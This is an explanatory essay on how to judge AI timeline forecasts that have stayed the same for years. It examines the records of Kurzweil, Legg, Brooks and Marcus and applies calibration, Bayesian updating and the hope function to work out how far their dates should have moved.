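# How to judge the credibility of AI timeline predictions that have not been revised for years

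## What an unrevised AI prediction is and why it is hard to judge

A timeline prediction states when a named level of artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. It may be a single year, a range, or a probability for each year. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, although forecasters set the threshold differently. Most forecasters revise their predictions as the field changes, but a few still name the same year after fifteen or more years in which AI has changed greatly.

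An unrevised prediction is hard to judge. The expert may have understood early where the technology was heading, so later events brought few surprises and little reason to change the date. Or the expert may have stopped following new developments and now repeats the date out of habit. The public record shows the same predicted year in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

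The best-known case is the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. In 1999, he forecast that computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029, according to Time's *Ray Kurzweil*. He saw no reason to adjust the date when interviewed in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), and the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still held to it in September 2026.

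Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in a 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that a more careful calculation put his average at 2028. About two years before 2028, he gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by that year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

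Some sceptics have also left their predictions unchanged. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who entered the field in 1976, published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, and wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he had not changed their text since. He reviewed them again in summer 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He still predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048, and one that understands human existence as a six-year-old does no earlier than 2050.

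These predictions take different forms, which affects what evidence could count against them. Kurzweil gives a deadline, so an arrival in 2027 would also satisfy his prediction. Brooks gives an earliest date, so only an earlier arrival can prove him wrong, and his prediction would hold even if the dog-like robot never came. Legg gives a range of years with a central estimate, which is the most informative of the three forms.

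### Distributions, medians, means and modes

A probability distribution over arrival years assigns a probability to each year in which AGI might arrive, and the probabilities add up to 100%.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 30% | 40% |
| 2029 | 15% | 55% |
| 2030 | 15% | 70% |
| 2035 | 20% | 90% |
| 2050 | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the first year by which the forecaster gives at least a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived, here 2029. The mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability, here about 2032. So one forecaster with one set of beliefs can truthfully answer "2028", "2029" or "2032" when asked when AGI will come.

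The mean, mode and median also respond differently when a forecaster changes their mind. If the forecaster moves the last 10% from 2050 to 2100, the mean rises to 2037, but the mode and median don't change. If the forecaster thinks AGI might never arrive, the mean is undefined, but the median still exists as long as "never" gets less than half of the probability. The median is therefore usually the safest figure to compare across years and people.

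Legg's post is a real example, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. He explained that he had not become more pessimistic during the year, but had quantified his beliefs more systematically, and the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the mean. An observer who noted "2025" in 1999 and "2028" in 2009 would therefore record a revision that never took place. An unchanged number can also hide a small revision. Legg's later statement gives 2028 as a median. His post contains no median, but in a distribution with a long tail of late years the median normally falls between the mode and the mean, which would put his at 2026 or 2027. His median may therefore have moved later by a year or two.

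Kurzweil's prediction raises a similar doubt, because he may have changed his estimate while repeating the same date. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that 2029 was starting to look like a conservative view. If he means it, his median is now earlier than 2029.

### Calibration

Legg's distribution has a width as well as a centre, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. Whether such a figure is justified depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 90% to a hundred different claims is well calibrated if about ninety of them come true. If only sixty do, the forecaster is overconfident, and an observer should read the next "90%" as closer to 60%.

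The researcher Carl Shulman challenged Legg on this point in the comments under the post. Shulman argued that the estimates of other people with comparable ability and knowledge did not cluster in the same window, so 90% confidence in it required a good explanation of why they had come to different conclusions. Legg replied that very few people followed all of theoretical neuroscience, its use for AGI and the growth of computing power, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that selection bias in whom he asked was quite likely. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI.

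Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Agreement among people whom the forecaster picked for sharing his interests is weak support for a window only eighteen years wide. This objection counts against the window's width but not its centre, because someone can be badly overconfident about a range and still put its middle in the right place. An arrival in 2030 would not settle whether the forecaster was well calibrated, since it would show only that one 90% claim came true, and calibration is a property of many claims.

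### Bayes' rule and the meaning of a surprise

Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose an observer gives AGI by 2029 a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI system then does something that the observer considered 60% likely by this time if AGI was on course for 2029, and 20% likely if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4 and the probability to about 43%. If the observer had considered the feat 60% likely in both cases, the ratio would be 1, and even an impressive feat would leave the probability at 20%.

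Changes in AI bear on a forecast only if they were more probable on one view of the future than on another, so a forecaster who expected them has less reason to move a date, however great they were. Kurzweil's forecast rests on exponential growth in computation, and he told TWiT that this growth made large language models possible. On his account, they arrived more or less on schedule, which should make him more confident in 2029 without changing the date.

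Brooks can make a similar but weaker claim. He predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would win general acceptance no earlier than 2023, and one did that year, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models. He foresaw roughly when a new idea would take hold, but to justify leaving the later dates in his table unchanged, he would have needed to foresee what the resulting systems could do.

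The same rule applies to the expert as well as to the date. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the expert still weighs evidence and that the expert has stopped listening. Suppose also, for illustration, that an expert who has stopped listening would repeat the old date with probability 90%, while for one who still weighs evidence, the good and bad news would cancel out and leave the date unchanged only 15% of the time. An unchanged date is then six times as likely if the expert has stopped listening, so seeing one raises the probability that the expert has stopped listening from 50% to about 86%.

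Suppose the expert has also published a yearly review of the prediction, as Legg was doing in 2009 and as Brooks has promised to do until 2050. If such a review is three times as probable from someone who is listening as from someone who is not, the odds that the expert is not listening fall from 6:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. How much a review should count depends on its content, because a person can repeat an old date every year without reconsidering it. Still, the example shows why constancy is evidence that an expert is not listening, but is seldom enough to establish it.

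### Unrevised and rolling predictions

An unrevised prediction keeps the same date and is easy to confuse with a rolling one, which keeps the same distance from the present. Kurzweil's unrevised prediction of 2029 was thirty years away in 1999 and is about three years away now. A person who said "in twenty years" in 1960, 1970 and 1980 made a rolling prediction, because the predicted year moved from 1980 to 1990 to 2000 while the wording stayed the same.

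Elon Musk's forecasts for self-driving cars are a familiar example. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 Musk put full autonomy about a year away. Something similar holds for predictions of human-level AI as a body. The *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) summarised a study, which Stuart Armstrong presented at that year's Singularity Summit, in which many of the predictions fell 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they dated from the 1950s or the 2000s. The pattern is one of a crowd, in which different people spoke in different decades, so it does not convict any single forecaster of rolling a date. (The study also compared experts with non-experts. AI Impacts, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that comparison to a spreadsheet error, and nobody should rely on it.)

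Repeatedly postponing a predicted date can be rational. If AGI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date would always be twenty years away, and a coherent forecaster would keep saying "in twenty years" until it arrived. But that forecaster would have to believe that a decade of research brings AGI no closer, which few people in the field would accept.

One clear advantage of an unrevised prediction is that its date eventually arrives and we can check it, whereas the latest version of a rolling prediction always gives a date still in the future. Many forecasters neither leave their dates unchanged nor keep postponing them. For example, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace a leading company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months, and listed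 the reasons.

### Whether the expert reasons well and whether the date is right

People who come across an unrevised prediction usually want to know whether the expert reasons well and whether the date is likely to be right, but they tend to treat these as one question.

Whether a prediction comes true is an imperfect guide to whether its author reasoned well. Suppose thirty-one people each draw a different year from a hat, from 2020 to 2050. If AGI arrives in that period, one of them will have named the exact year. A careful forecaster who gives events a 70% chance will be wrong about three times in ten, and those misses are not a sign of bad reasoning. So a correct date makes it more likely that its author reasoned well, but only modestly when many people were guessing.

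Other people can also come to support a predicted date independently of the person who first named it. In 2002 Kurzweil made a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. Kurzweil set out the rules of the bet in *A wager on the Turing test*. Barnett (2020) put its terms to the public on the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 the forecasters there gave Kurzweil's side 85%. According to Time, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio expected in 1999 that human-level AI would take much longer than Kurzweil predicted, but they have since changed their minds.

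This is a good reason to take 2029 more seriously than most people did in 1999, but a weaker reason to credit Kurzweil's 1999 argument. The later forecasters had seen the AI of the 2020s and may have reached a similar date for different reasons. Metaculus's figure is also for passing a conversation test, which Kurzweil treats as the same prediction as reaching AGI, though others need not equate the two.

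As of December 2026, the predictions for 2028 and 2029 are not yet due, and Brooks's prediction about a dog has more than twenty years left, so anyone using them to plan a career or a policy has to judge them before knowing how they turn out. Even when the years arrive, people may not agree on the result. Legg predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny that AGI had happened when it did, and Kurzweil expected about five years of argument over whether machines were passing the Turing test.

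The observer first recovers the original prediction, checks that it stayed the same, calculates how far it should have moved, and compares the expert with forecasters who did revise. The observer then examines why this expert did not revise, scores the expert's interim claims (checkable predictions that fall due before the main date), and considers the general record of long-range forecasts. After allowing for luck, the observer can decide how much weight the date deserves, applying the same rules to Brooks as to Kurzweil and Legg.

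## Recovering what was predicted and checking that it stayed the same

An observer starts with the earliest dated statement in the forecaster's own words and writes down the year, the level of AI, the probability or range, and any conditions. The observer then does the same for every later restatement and compares the entries line by line. Any detail the forecaster left out should stay blank. If the forecaster gave no definition in 2009, for example, the observer should not borrow one from 2025, because the comparison is meant to test whether the two match.

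Old predictions can be hard to find in their original form. The blog post in which Legg set out his distribution, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, survives in copies that other people made. One copy, which a reader forwarded to a mailing list, is dated 7 December 2009. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported the same years and 90% range that month while arguing that such forecasts were too optimistic. A critic had no motive to improve Legg's figures, so the surviving copies are very likely accurate. The link to Legg's graph of the distribution later broke, and a reader, Tim Tyler, uploaded a backup.

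The date of each restatement also needs checking. The BBC Science Focus interview with Kurzweil has a 2026 copyright line at the foot of the page, but the article presents his 2024 book as his latest view of the future. The interview probably records what he thought in 2024. If so, dating it to 2026 would credit him with a restatement he did not make that year.

A prediction that something will happen "by" a given year can mean by the start of that year or by the end. In Patel's October 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg joked that when 2029 came someone would tell him he had been wrong, so his "by 2028" means by the end of 2028. Kurzweil's "by 2029" could mean either. That one-year difference hardly mattered in 1999, but it is now about a third of the time remaining.

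### Shane Legg

Legg's main statements, set out in this way, look like this:

| Statement | Date and probability | Target | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, December 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 | "Roughly human level AGI" | None stated |
| Interview on the LessWrong forum, 2011 | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence | No wars or disasters, and favourable politics and economics |
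| Blog post, 31 December 2011 | Log-normal distribution, mean 2028, mode 2025 | Human-level AGI | Nothing "crazy", such as a nuclear war |
| Podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do | None stated |
| Google DeepMind podcast, December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | "Minimal AGI", in almost the same words as in 2023 | None stated |

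The year 2028 appears in every row, but it is a mean in the two blog posts and a median in the other three statements. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which gives the waiting time itself a long tail of late dates. The mean, median and mode of such a distribution have a fixed relation:

median = cube root of (mean × mean × mode)

Legg's mean was 17 years after 2011, and his mode was 14 years after. The median was therefore the cube root of 17 × 17 × 14, or about 15.9 years, which puts it in 2027. The same curve gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2021 and a 90% chance by 2036.

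In the LessWrong interview, Alexander Kruel asked Legg for the years by which he gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. His 50% year is only one year later than the curve's, but his answers leave a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, while the curve leaves less than 1%. A log-normal curve fitted to the interview answers would have its mean at about 2032. So within a single year Legg used 2028 both as the mean of a narrow distribution and as the median of a much wider one, and on 31 December he wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged.

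Legg may have answered Kruel in round numbers without consulting his curve. We can recover the centre of his forecast to within about a year, but not its width. A later figure adds to the doubt. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports second-hand that in 2023 Legg gave 80% to arrival before 2037. The curve from December 2011 implies about 91% for the same period, and the curve fitted to the interview implies about 74%.

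Legg remembers his prediction as more consistent than the documents show. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Hannah Fry asked whether he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He said yes and told listeners they could see this on his blog from 2009, but that post gives no 50% date. A 2023 TIME profile says he made the 50% prediction more than two decades earlier, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Yet in 2009 he wrote that his prediction for the previous ten years had been 2025. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated early interview, he also expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s.

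The LessWrong interview is therefore the earliest of these documents to contain a 50% chance by 2028. The discrepancy is a few years at most, but someone who relied on Legg's memory would date the exact forecast about ten years too early. The recollections also establish that Legg formed his view by reading Kurzweil, so the two men's dates are not independent evidence.

### Whether "human level" and "minimal AGI" are the same target

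In the DeepMind podcast, Legg described a scale from minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive things that people typically do, to full AGI, which can do everything human minds have achieved, including creating new theories in physics and great symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If "human level" meant minimal AGI in 2011, his prediction is still 2028. If it meant full AGI, he has moved his prediction from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034, and 2028 is now his date for minimal AGI, an easier target.

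The early documents do not settle this, because Legg did not define "artificial general intelligence" in them. He told Google DeepMind that he was thinking of a field of study when he suggested the name. Other people then began asking when AGI would arrive, using the term to mean a kind of machine, and he conceded that not defining it had perhaps been a mistake.

The 2023 interview partly clarifies what Legg meant by "human level". Patel asked what a system would have to do for Legg to agree that it had reached that level. Legg replied that he would want it to pass a very broad set of tests of what people can do, and then people would deliberately search for an ordinary cognitive task it failed. If they could not find one, he would accept that it had probably reached human level. In 2025 he proposed the same two stages for minimal AGI, with a team searching for a month or two or longer and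 free to look inside the system. So "human level" in 2023 and "minimal AGI" in 2025 refer to the same target.

The years between 2011 and 2023 remain to be checked. The word "roughly" in the 2009 post suggests a modest threshold, as does Legg's expectation that sceptics would deny that human-level AI had arrived. Few people would deny this if a machine had just produced the successor to quantum theory. In the LessWrong interview, he called "human level" a rather vague term and expected a machine to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Minimal AGI is stricter than this in one respect, since a machine doesn't qualify if it falls below ordinary human performance on any typical task.

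Legg probably meant something close to minimal AGI all along, and nothing in the record shows him lowering his standard for AGI to keep the date. But this is a judgement about an undefined phrase. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* treats it as a fact, stating that in 2009 he first gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028. The definition dates from the 2020s and the probability from 2011, and the 2009 post contains neither.

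### Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's date is easier to follow than Legg's. He has named 2029 every time, including in interviews about his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* in June 2024, and he gives no probability or range to compare. It is harder to establish what he expects to happen by then.

In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test and AGI would arrive, meaning a computer could do basically anything a human can. His 2002 bet with Mitchell Kapor covers only the Turing test, but sets detailed rules for it. Three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with the machine and two hours with each of three people. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median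 rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

These rules are much more demanding than a five-minute chat, and they give Kurzweil's forecast a result that outsiders can check. But passing the test is different from reaching AGI. A machine might converse convincingly for two hours and still be unable to run a research project for a month, and a machine that could do any office job might fail because it knew too much or because its developers had trained it never to pretend to be a person. An observer should therefore record whether Kurzweil wins the bet separately from whether he is right about AGI.

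Kurzweil's definition of AGI came into question in June 2024, after he told the journalist Steven Levy that AI might not match the best human poets by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI forecasts, took this to mean that Kurzweil had moved AGI to a later year, perhaps 2032. Kurzweil replied in an email, which Marcus (2024) published, that he had "not revised and not redefined" his prediction. He still expected AGI by 2029 and still defined it as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, which he considered a lower bar than writing as well as the best poets.

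Marcus was right to withdraw the claim that the date had moved, but it is less clear whether the definition stayed the same. On the radio that same month, Kurzweil said "anything a human can do", which would include writing great poetry, since some humans do it, while the email's "any cognitive task an educated human can" leaves it out. Both phrases come from 2024, so the difference may only show that he speaks loosely in interviews, and an observer has to check the wording of the 1999 book to tell whether the definition changed. The observer should still write down the narrower version, because the tasks it leaves out are among the likeliest to be late. If AI in 2029 matches most graduates but no great writers, Kurzweil will have been right under the email's definition and wrong under the radio interview's.

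Legg and Kurzweil each now have two thresholds, a lower one that keeps the old date and a higher one with a later date. One reason is innocent: hardly anyone needed to say whether human-level AI included poetry when it was thirty years off, but forecasters have to make such distinctions once real systems are good at some things and bad at others. These distinctions also make it easier to claim success. The safest approach is to judge the forecast by the earliest definition the forecaster wrote down or, if there is none, to give the result under both thresholds.

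Kurzweil told Science Friday that he saw no reason to change his 2029 date but that AI would probably reach the milestone sooner. He similarly told BBC Science Focus that 2029 looked conservative. An observer should record 2029 as a deadline he expects AI to beat, and count the published prediction as unrevised.

### Rodney Brooks and Gary Marcus

Sceptics' predictions should be checked in the same way. Brooks makes this easy by putting his yearly comments beside the original wording, so anyone can compare the 2018 text with the latest review without relying on his memory or a journalist's summary.

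Brooks was writing about robots and gave no date for AGI as such, so treating his predictions as claims about AGI risks misrepresenting them. The dog-like robot he ruled out before 2048 needs a body and must behave well around people all day. Legg's minimal AGI has neither requirement, so it could arrive in 2028 without refuting that prediction. Brooks also ruled out a robot with a six-year-old's understanding before 2050. That prediction comes closer to contradicting Legg, because understanding other people at that level is surely among the cognitive abilities people typically have.

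Brooks is also strict about the wording of other people's forecasts. When someone on Twitter took remarks by Elon Musk to mean that a million autonomous taxis would be on the road by 2020, Brooks proposed counting only the truly autonomous ones. Without that restriction, a carmaker could reach the number with cars that still needed a driver.

Marcus's position goes back at least to May 2022, when Musk said that AGI would arrive by 2029 and Marcus challenged him to a $100,000 bet, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. Marcus proposed five tests, including following the plot of a film, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI passed at least three. In June 2024 Marcus repeated that AGI would not arrive by 2029 and referred readers to criteria he had already published.

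Marcus has defined his prediction more carefully than Legg or Kurzweil, because a list of named tests is easier to hold constant than a phrase such as "human level". His tests also set a different standard from Kurzweil's definition. AI could pass three of the five tests, which would make Marcus wrong, and still fall short of an educated person at many kinds of work, so Kurzweil would not yet be right. The kitchen test also requires a capable robot, whereas Kurzweil's definition covers only cognitive tasks. An observer has to choose a definition before judging which of them was right about 2029.

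His prediction is also much more recent than the others. Keeping the same date from 2022 to 2024 is less impressive than keeping one from 1999 to 2026, although AI changed a good deal in those two years.

### Errors in archives and press reports

Collections of old AI predictions save time, but they can introduce errors. The *Shane Legg* entry in the online archive Boys Who Cried AI lists 2018 as his predicted year and treats the prediction as incorrect. But the same entry, citing the LessWrong interview, quotes him as saying that human-level AI will be "passed in the mid 2020s", with a modal estimate of 2025 and significant probability around 2018.

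The interview contains no such passage, and the quotation appears to be a composite. Its opening words closely resemble a sentence in the interview with Despres, its mode matches the one in Legg's blog posts, and 2018 is the year he gave Kruel for a 10% chance. Each part has some basis in what Legg believed, so the error is hard to notice without opening the cited page.

The archive's error in scoring Legg's prediction is more serious than its error in quoting it. Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, which meant a 90% chance that it would not. It did not arrive by then, and the archive counted this against him. Under this rule, every forecaster who honestly reports a small chance of an early arrival would eventually acquire a failed prediction, while one who named a single late year would not.

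The same archive's entry on Kurzweil gives his predicted year as 2019, not 2029. It quotes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as saying that a $1,000 device by then roughly equals the computing ability of the human brain and, after an ellipsis, that "Computers routinely pass the Turing Test". The first statement is about the price of hardware and the second is about what computers can do, so they may refer to different years, and an observer has to read the omitted text in the book before accepting 2019. Kurzweil's own account and the terms of his 2002 bet both point to 2029, and he is unlikely to have bet on that year if he had expected computers to pass the test routinely ten years earlier.

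The sentence about hardware is also worth checking against Kurzweil's later account. If the archive quotes it correctly, he expected affordable hardware to match the brain in 2019, ten years before AI matched human intelligence. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he had expected computing to reach the level needed for human abilities in 2029, and he put that level at about a trillion calculations per second. The two statements may use different measures. If they use the same one, the argument for 2029 has changed while the date has not, and the observer should record that change as carefully as a change of definition.

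News reports can change a forecast by shortening it. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* put "In 5 Years" in its headline, though Legg had given AGI a 50% chance in that time and told Patel he would not be surprised if it took longer. A news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation traces the 50% figure to the blog post from the end of 2011, which gives 2028 as a mean. Treating that mean as the median moves Legg's median by only a year, because his distribution was narrow. With the wider distribution he gave Kruel, the same mistake would produce an error of about four years.

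Secondary sources are still useful for finding originals. The safe way to use one is to follow its citation and search the cited page for the quoted words. If the words aren't there, the quotation should be left out of the record, even if it sounds like something the forecaster would say.

### The four records compared

A prediction counts as unrevised here if both its date and target have stayed the same. It takes a separate calculation to work out what Legg's original distribution implies now that several of the years it covers have passed without AGI.

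| Forecaster | First date given | Definition then | Definition now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2025, from about 1999; 50% by 2028, from 2011 | "Roughly human level AGI", with no definition | Minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive things people typically do | Central date unrevised since 2009 to within a year or two; target probably the same; range inconsistent |
| Kurzweil | 2029, from 1999 | Passing the Turing test, and AGI able to do anything a human can, as he recalled it in 2024 | Any cognitive task an educated human can perform, with the best poets as a higher bar | Date unrevised; definition possibly narrower; he now thinks an earlier arrival likely |
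| Brooks | No earlier than 2048 for a dog-like robot and 2050 for a six-year-old's understanding, from 2018 | Described qualities of robots, not AGI | The same text | Unrevised |
| Marcus | Not by 2029, from 2022 | Fewer than three of five named tests passed | Criteria he had already published | Unrevised as of June 2024 |

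## Calculating how far the date should have moved

A forecast of when something will happen has to change even if no news arrives. Every year that ends without AGI rules out dates to which the forecaster had given some probability, and moving that probability to the remaining years makes the median later. If someone gives the same median fifteen years later, either other evidence moved it earlier by as much as the passing years moved it later, or the forecaster forgot to account for those years. An observer can calculate how strong that evidence would have had to be.

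### Waiting as evidence

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, used the example of a bus to pose the problem. A tourist reaches a stop at 11.30 p.m. in a city where 60% of routes still run at that hour. If this route runs, a bus will come before midnight, and it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals. How likely is a bus to come before midnight if none has come by 11.45?

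One student solved this by counting. Six intervals share the 60%, so each is worth 10%, and the 40% chance that the route has stopped is worth four more slots of the same size. After three empty intervals, three of the original six remain, along with the four slots for a stopped route. The chance is therefore 3 in 7, or 43%. In general, if a starting probability L is spread evenly over n intervals, the chance after i empty ones is

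L × (n − i) ÷ (n − i × L)

| Time, with no bus so far | Chance of a bus before midnight | Chance in the next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 11.30 | 60% | 10% |
| 11.35 | 56% | 11% |
| 11.45 | 43% | 14% |
| 11.55 | 20% | 20% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Likewise, a forecaster can rightly think AGI is more likely to arrive next year than in any earlier year while growing less confident that it will arrive by the deadline.

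Few people make this adjustment unprompted. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the bus problem and an equivalent one about searching a desk for a letter. None of the students who had to supply numbers got all three right. In 43 of the 122 answers, the student assumed that the overall chance stays the same however long the search goes on. One student, for example, put the chance of finding the letter in the desk at 80% throughout. A forecaster who repeats "50% by 2028" every year only because it was last year's figure is making the same mistake. The students had no reputation to protect, so a forecaster who makes this mistake isn't necessarily being stubborn.

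Investors with money at stake do better, though not perfectly. *No News is News* (Giglio and Shue, 2013) studied more than 5,000 announced company mergers. The chance that a pending merger completes in a given week rises until about the 25th week and then falls to almost nothing after a year, so investors can learn something from the passage of time alone. Their beliefs, inferred from share prices, varied about 25% less than the true rates. AGI forecasters may well neglect the passage of time more, because investors had thousands of earlier mergers to learn from and there are no earlier arrivals of AGI.

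### Legg's forecast if only time had passed

The calculation for AGI assumes that it has not arrived by December 2026, which some people in the industry dispute. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Legg rejected both claims in September 2026 and repeated his 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind described AGI as close that week, which also implies that it had not arrived. The calculation should use Legg's standard because the forecast is his. If an observer accepts Brockman's claim instead, the forecast has already come true and there is no median to move.

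In his blog post of 31 December 2011, Legg gave a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. Two formulas connect these to the median and to sigma (σ), which sets the width of the curve:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

mode = median ÷ e^(σ²)

Dividing the mean by the mode cancels the median and leaves e^(1.5σ²). Counting from the end of 2011 to the start of each named year, the mean is 16 years away and the mode is 13. Their ratio is 1.231, whose natural logarithm is 0.208. Dividing that by 1.5 gives a σ² of 0.138, so σ is about 0.37 and the median is 14.9 years away, in December 2026.

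Half of the probability in Legg's 2011 curve was therefore on dates that have now passed. The remaining half has to be doubled to total 100%, and the new median is the date that splits it equally. The original curve reached 75% on that date, which is early in 2031, 19.2 years after the end of 2011. The passage of time alone has made Legg's median more than four years later.

The result hardly depends on how one reads the dates. If 2028 and 2025 mean the ends of those years, the waits are 17 and 14 years, and the original median falls in late 2027, as in the earlier cube-root calculation. The updated median is then mid-2031.

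How far the median should move depends a great deal on the width of the curve. The answers Legg gave in his 2011 interview, 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, give a sigma of about 0.72. That curve puts much more probability on distant years, so the median moves further when the early years are ruled out. The same wait moves it from 2028 to late 2036.

| AGI has not arrived by | Median from the December 2011 blog post | Median from the 2011 interview |
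|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 2026 | 2028 |
| End of 2016 | 2026 | 2028 |
| End of 2020 | 2027 | 2031 |
| End of 2023 | 2029 | 2034 |
| December 2026 | 2031 | 2036 |
| End of 2028 | 2032 | 2039 |

The first few years without AGI should barely have moved Legg's date, because he never expected AGI in the early 2010s. On the blog post's curve, only about 9% of the probability fell before 2021. So an unchanged date was unremarkable in 2016, but it needs an explanation now.

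### The evidence needed to keep the date in place

The blog post's curve, updated only for the time that has passed without AGI, gives a 27% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Legg says 50%. Reaching 50% requires other evidence that is about 2.7 times as probable if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 as it is if AGI arrives later. The interview's curve, updated the same way, gives only 13%, so the likelihood ratio has to be about 6.5.

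Neither figure is very large. The single feat in the earlier example of Bayes' rule supplied a ratio of 3. Something in AI since 2011 could plausibly have supplied as much, so it is at least possible to justify Legg's unchanged prediction.

The timing of the evidence is more revealing than its total. When Legg told Patel in October 2023 that he gave AGI 50% by 2028, waiting alone would have brought the blog post's curve to about 51% by the end of 2028. On that curve, developments in AI between 2011 and 2023 left his forecast roughly where the passage of time would have put it, so nearly all of the 2.7 has to come from the three years since. The interview's curve also needs a ratio of about 2.7 for those three years, after a ratio of about 2.4 up to October 2023. An observer who could ask Legg one question should therefore ask what he has learned since 2023 that he did not already expect.

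Kurzweil's forecast is harder to treat this way because he gave a deadline without a probability. Suppose that at the end of 1999 he had given AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, spread evenly over the thirty years. After twenty-seven years without AGI, the bus formula would lower that to 29%. But his argument rests on exponential growth, which puts most of the progress near the end. If he had placed all of the 80% on the last three years, he could still say 80% after the first twenty-seven. Years without AGI count against a forecast only to the extent that the forecaster expected it to arrive in those years, and Kurzweil never said how likely he thought an earlier arrival was.

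The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. A sceptic who in mid-2022 gave AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2029, spread evenly, should have lowered this to about 9% after four and a half years without it. One who still says 20% has either in effect accepted evidence for earlier AI with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 or ignored the time that has passed. Brooks ruled out his dog-like robot before 2048, so he put no probability on the years that have passed and has none to move. Each year without the robot is slight evidence for his view over that of anyone who expected it sooner. If his date should have changed, the reason must be what robots and AI systems can now do.

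### Why steady revisions can be rational

If forecasters expect next year's evidence to raise their probability from 50% to 60% on average, they should already say 60%. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, each weighted by its likelihood. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Legg's curve follows the rule. In 2011 it gave a 50% chance of AGI by December 2026 and a 64% chance by the end of 2028. The 64% would rise to 100% if AGI arrived by December 2026 and fall to 27% if it didn't. These outcomes were equally likely, and the average of 100% and 27% is about 64%. So in 2011 Legg could not have expected his confidence to rise or fall on average, even though he could have calculated exactly how far it would fall if AGI had not arrived by December 2026.

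The rule applies to probabilities and means, but not to medians. The median date moves later every year that AGI doesn't arrive, and the forecaster can predict this from the start.

Gregory Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a rational forecast can move steadily in one direction, because the rule fixes only the average of the later probabilities. Many small steps one way can balance a rare large step the other way. Lewis was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, who had said roughly that a rational forecast should move up and down at random and that steady movement in one direction shows bad reasoning.

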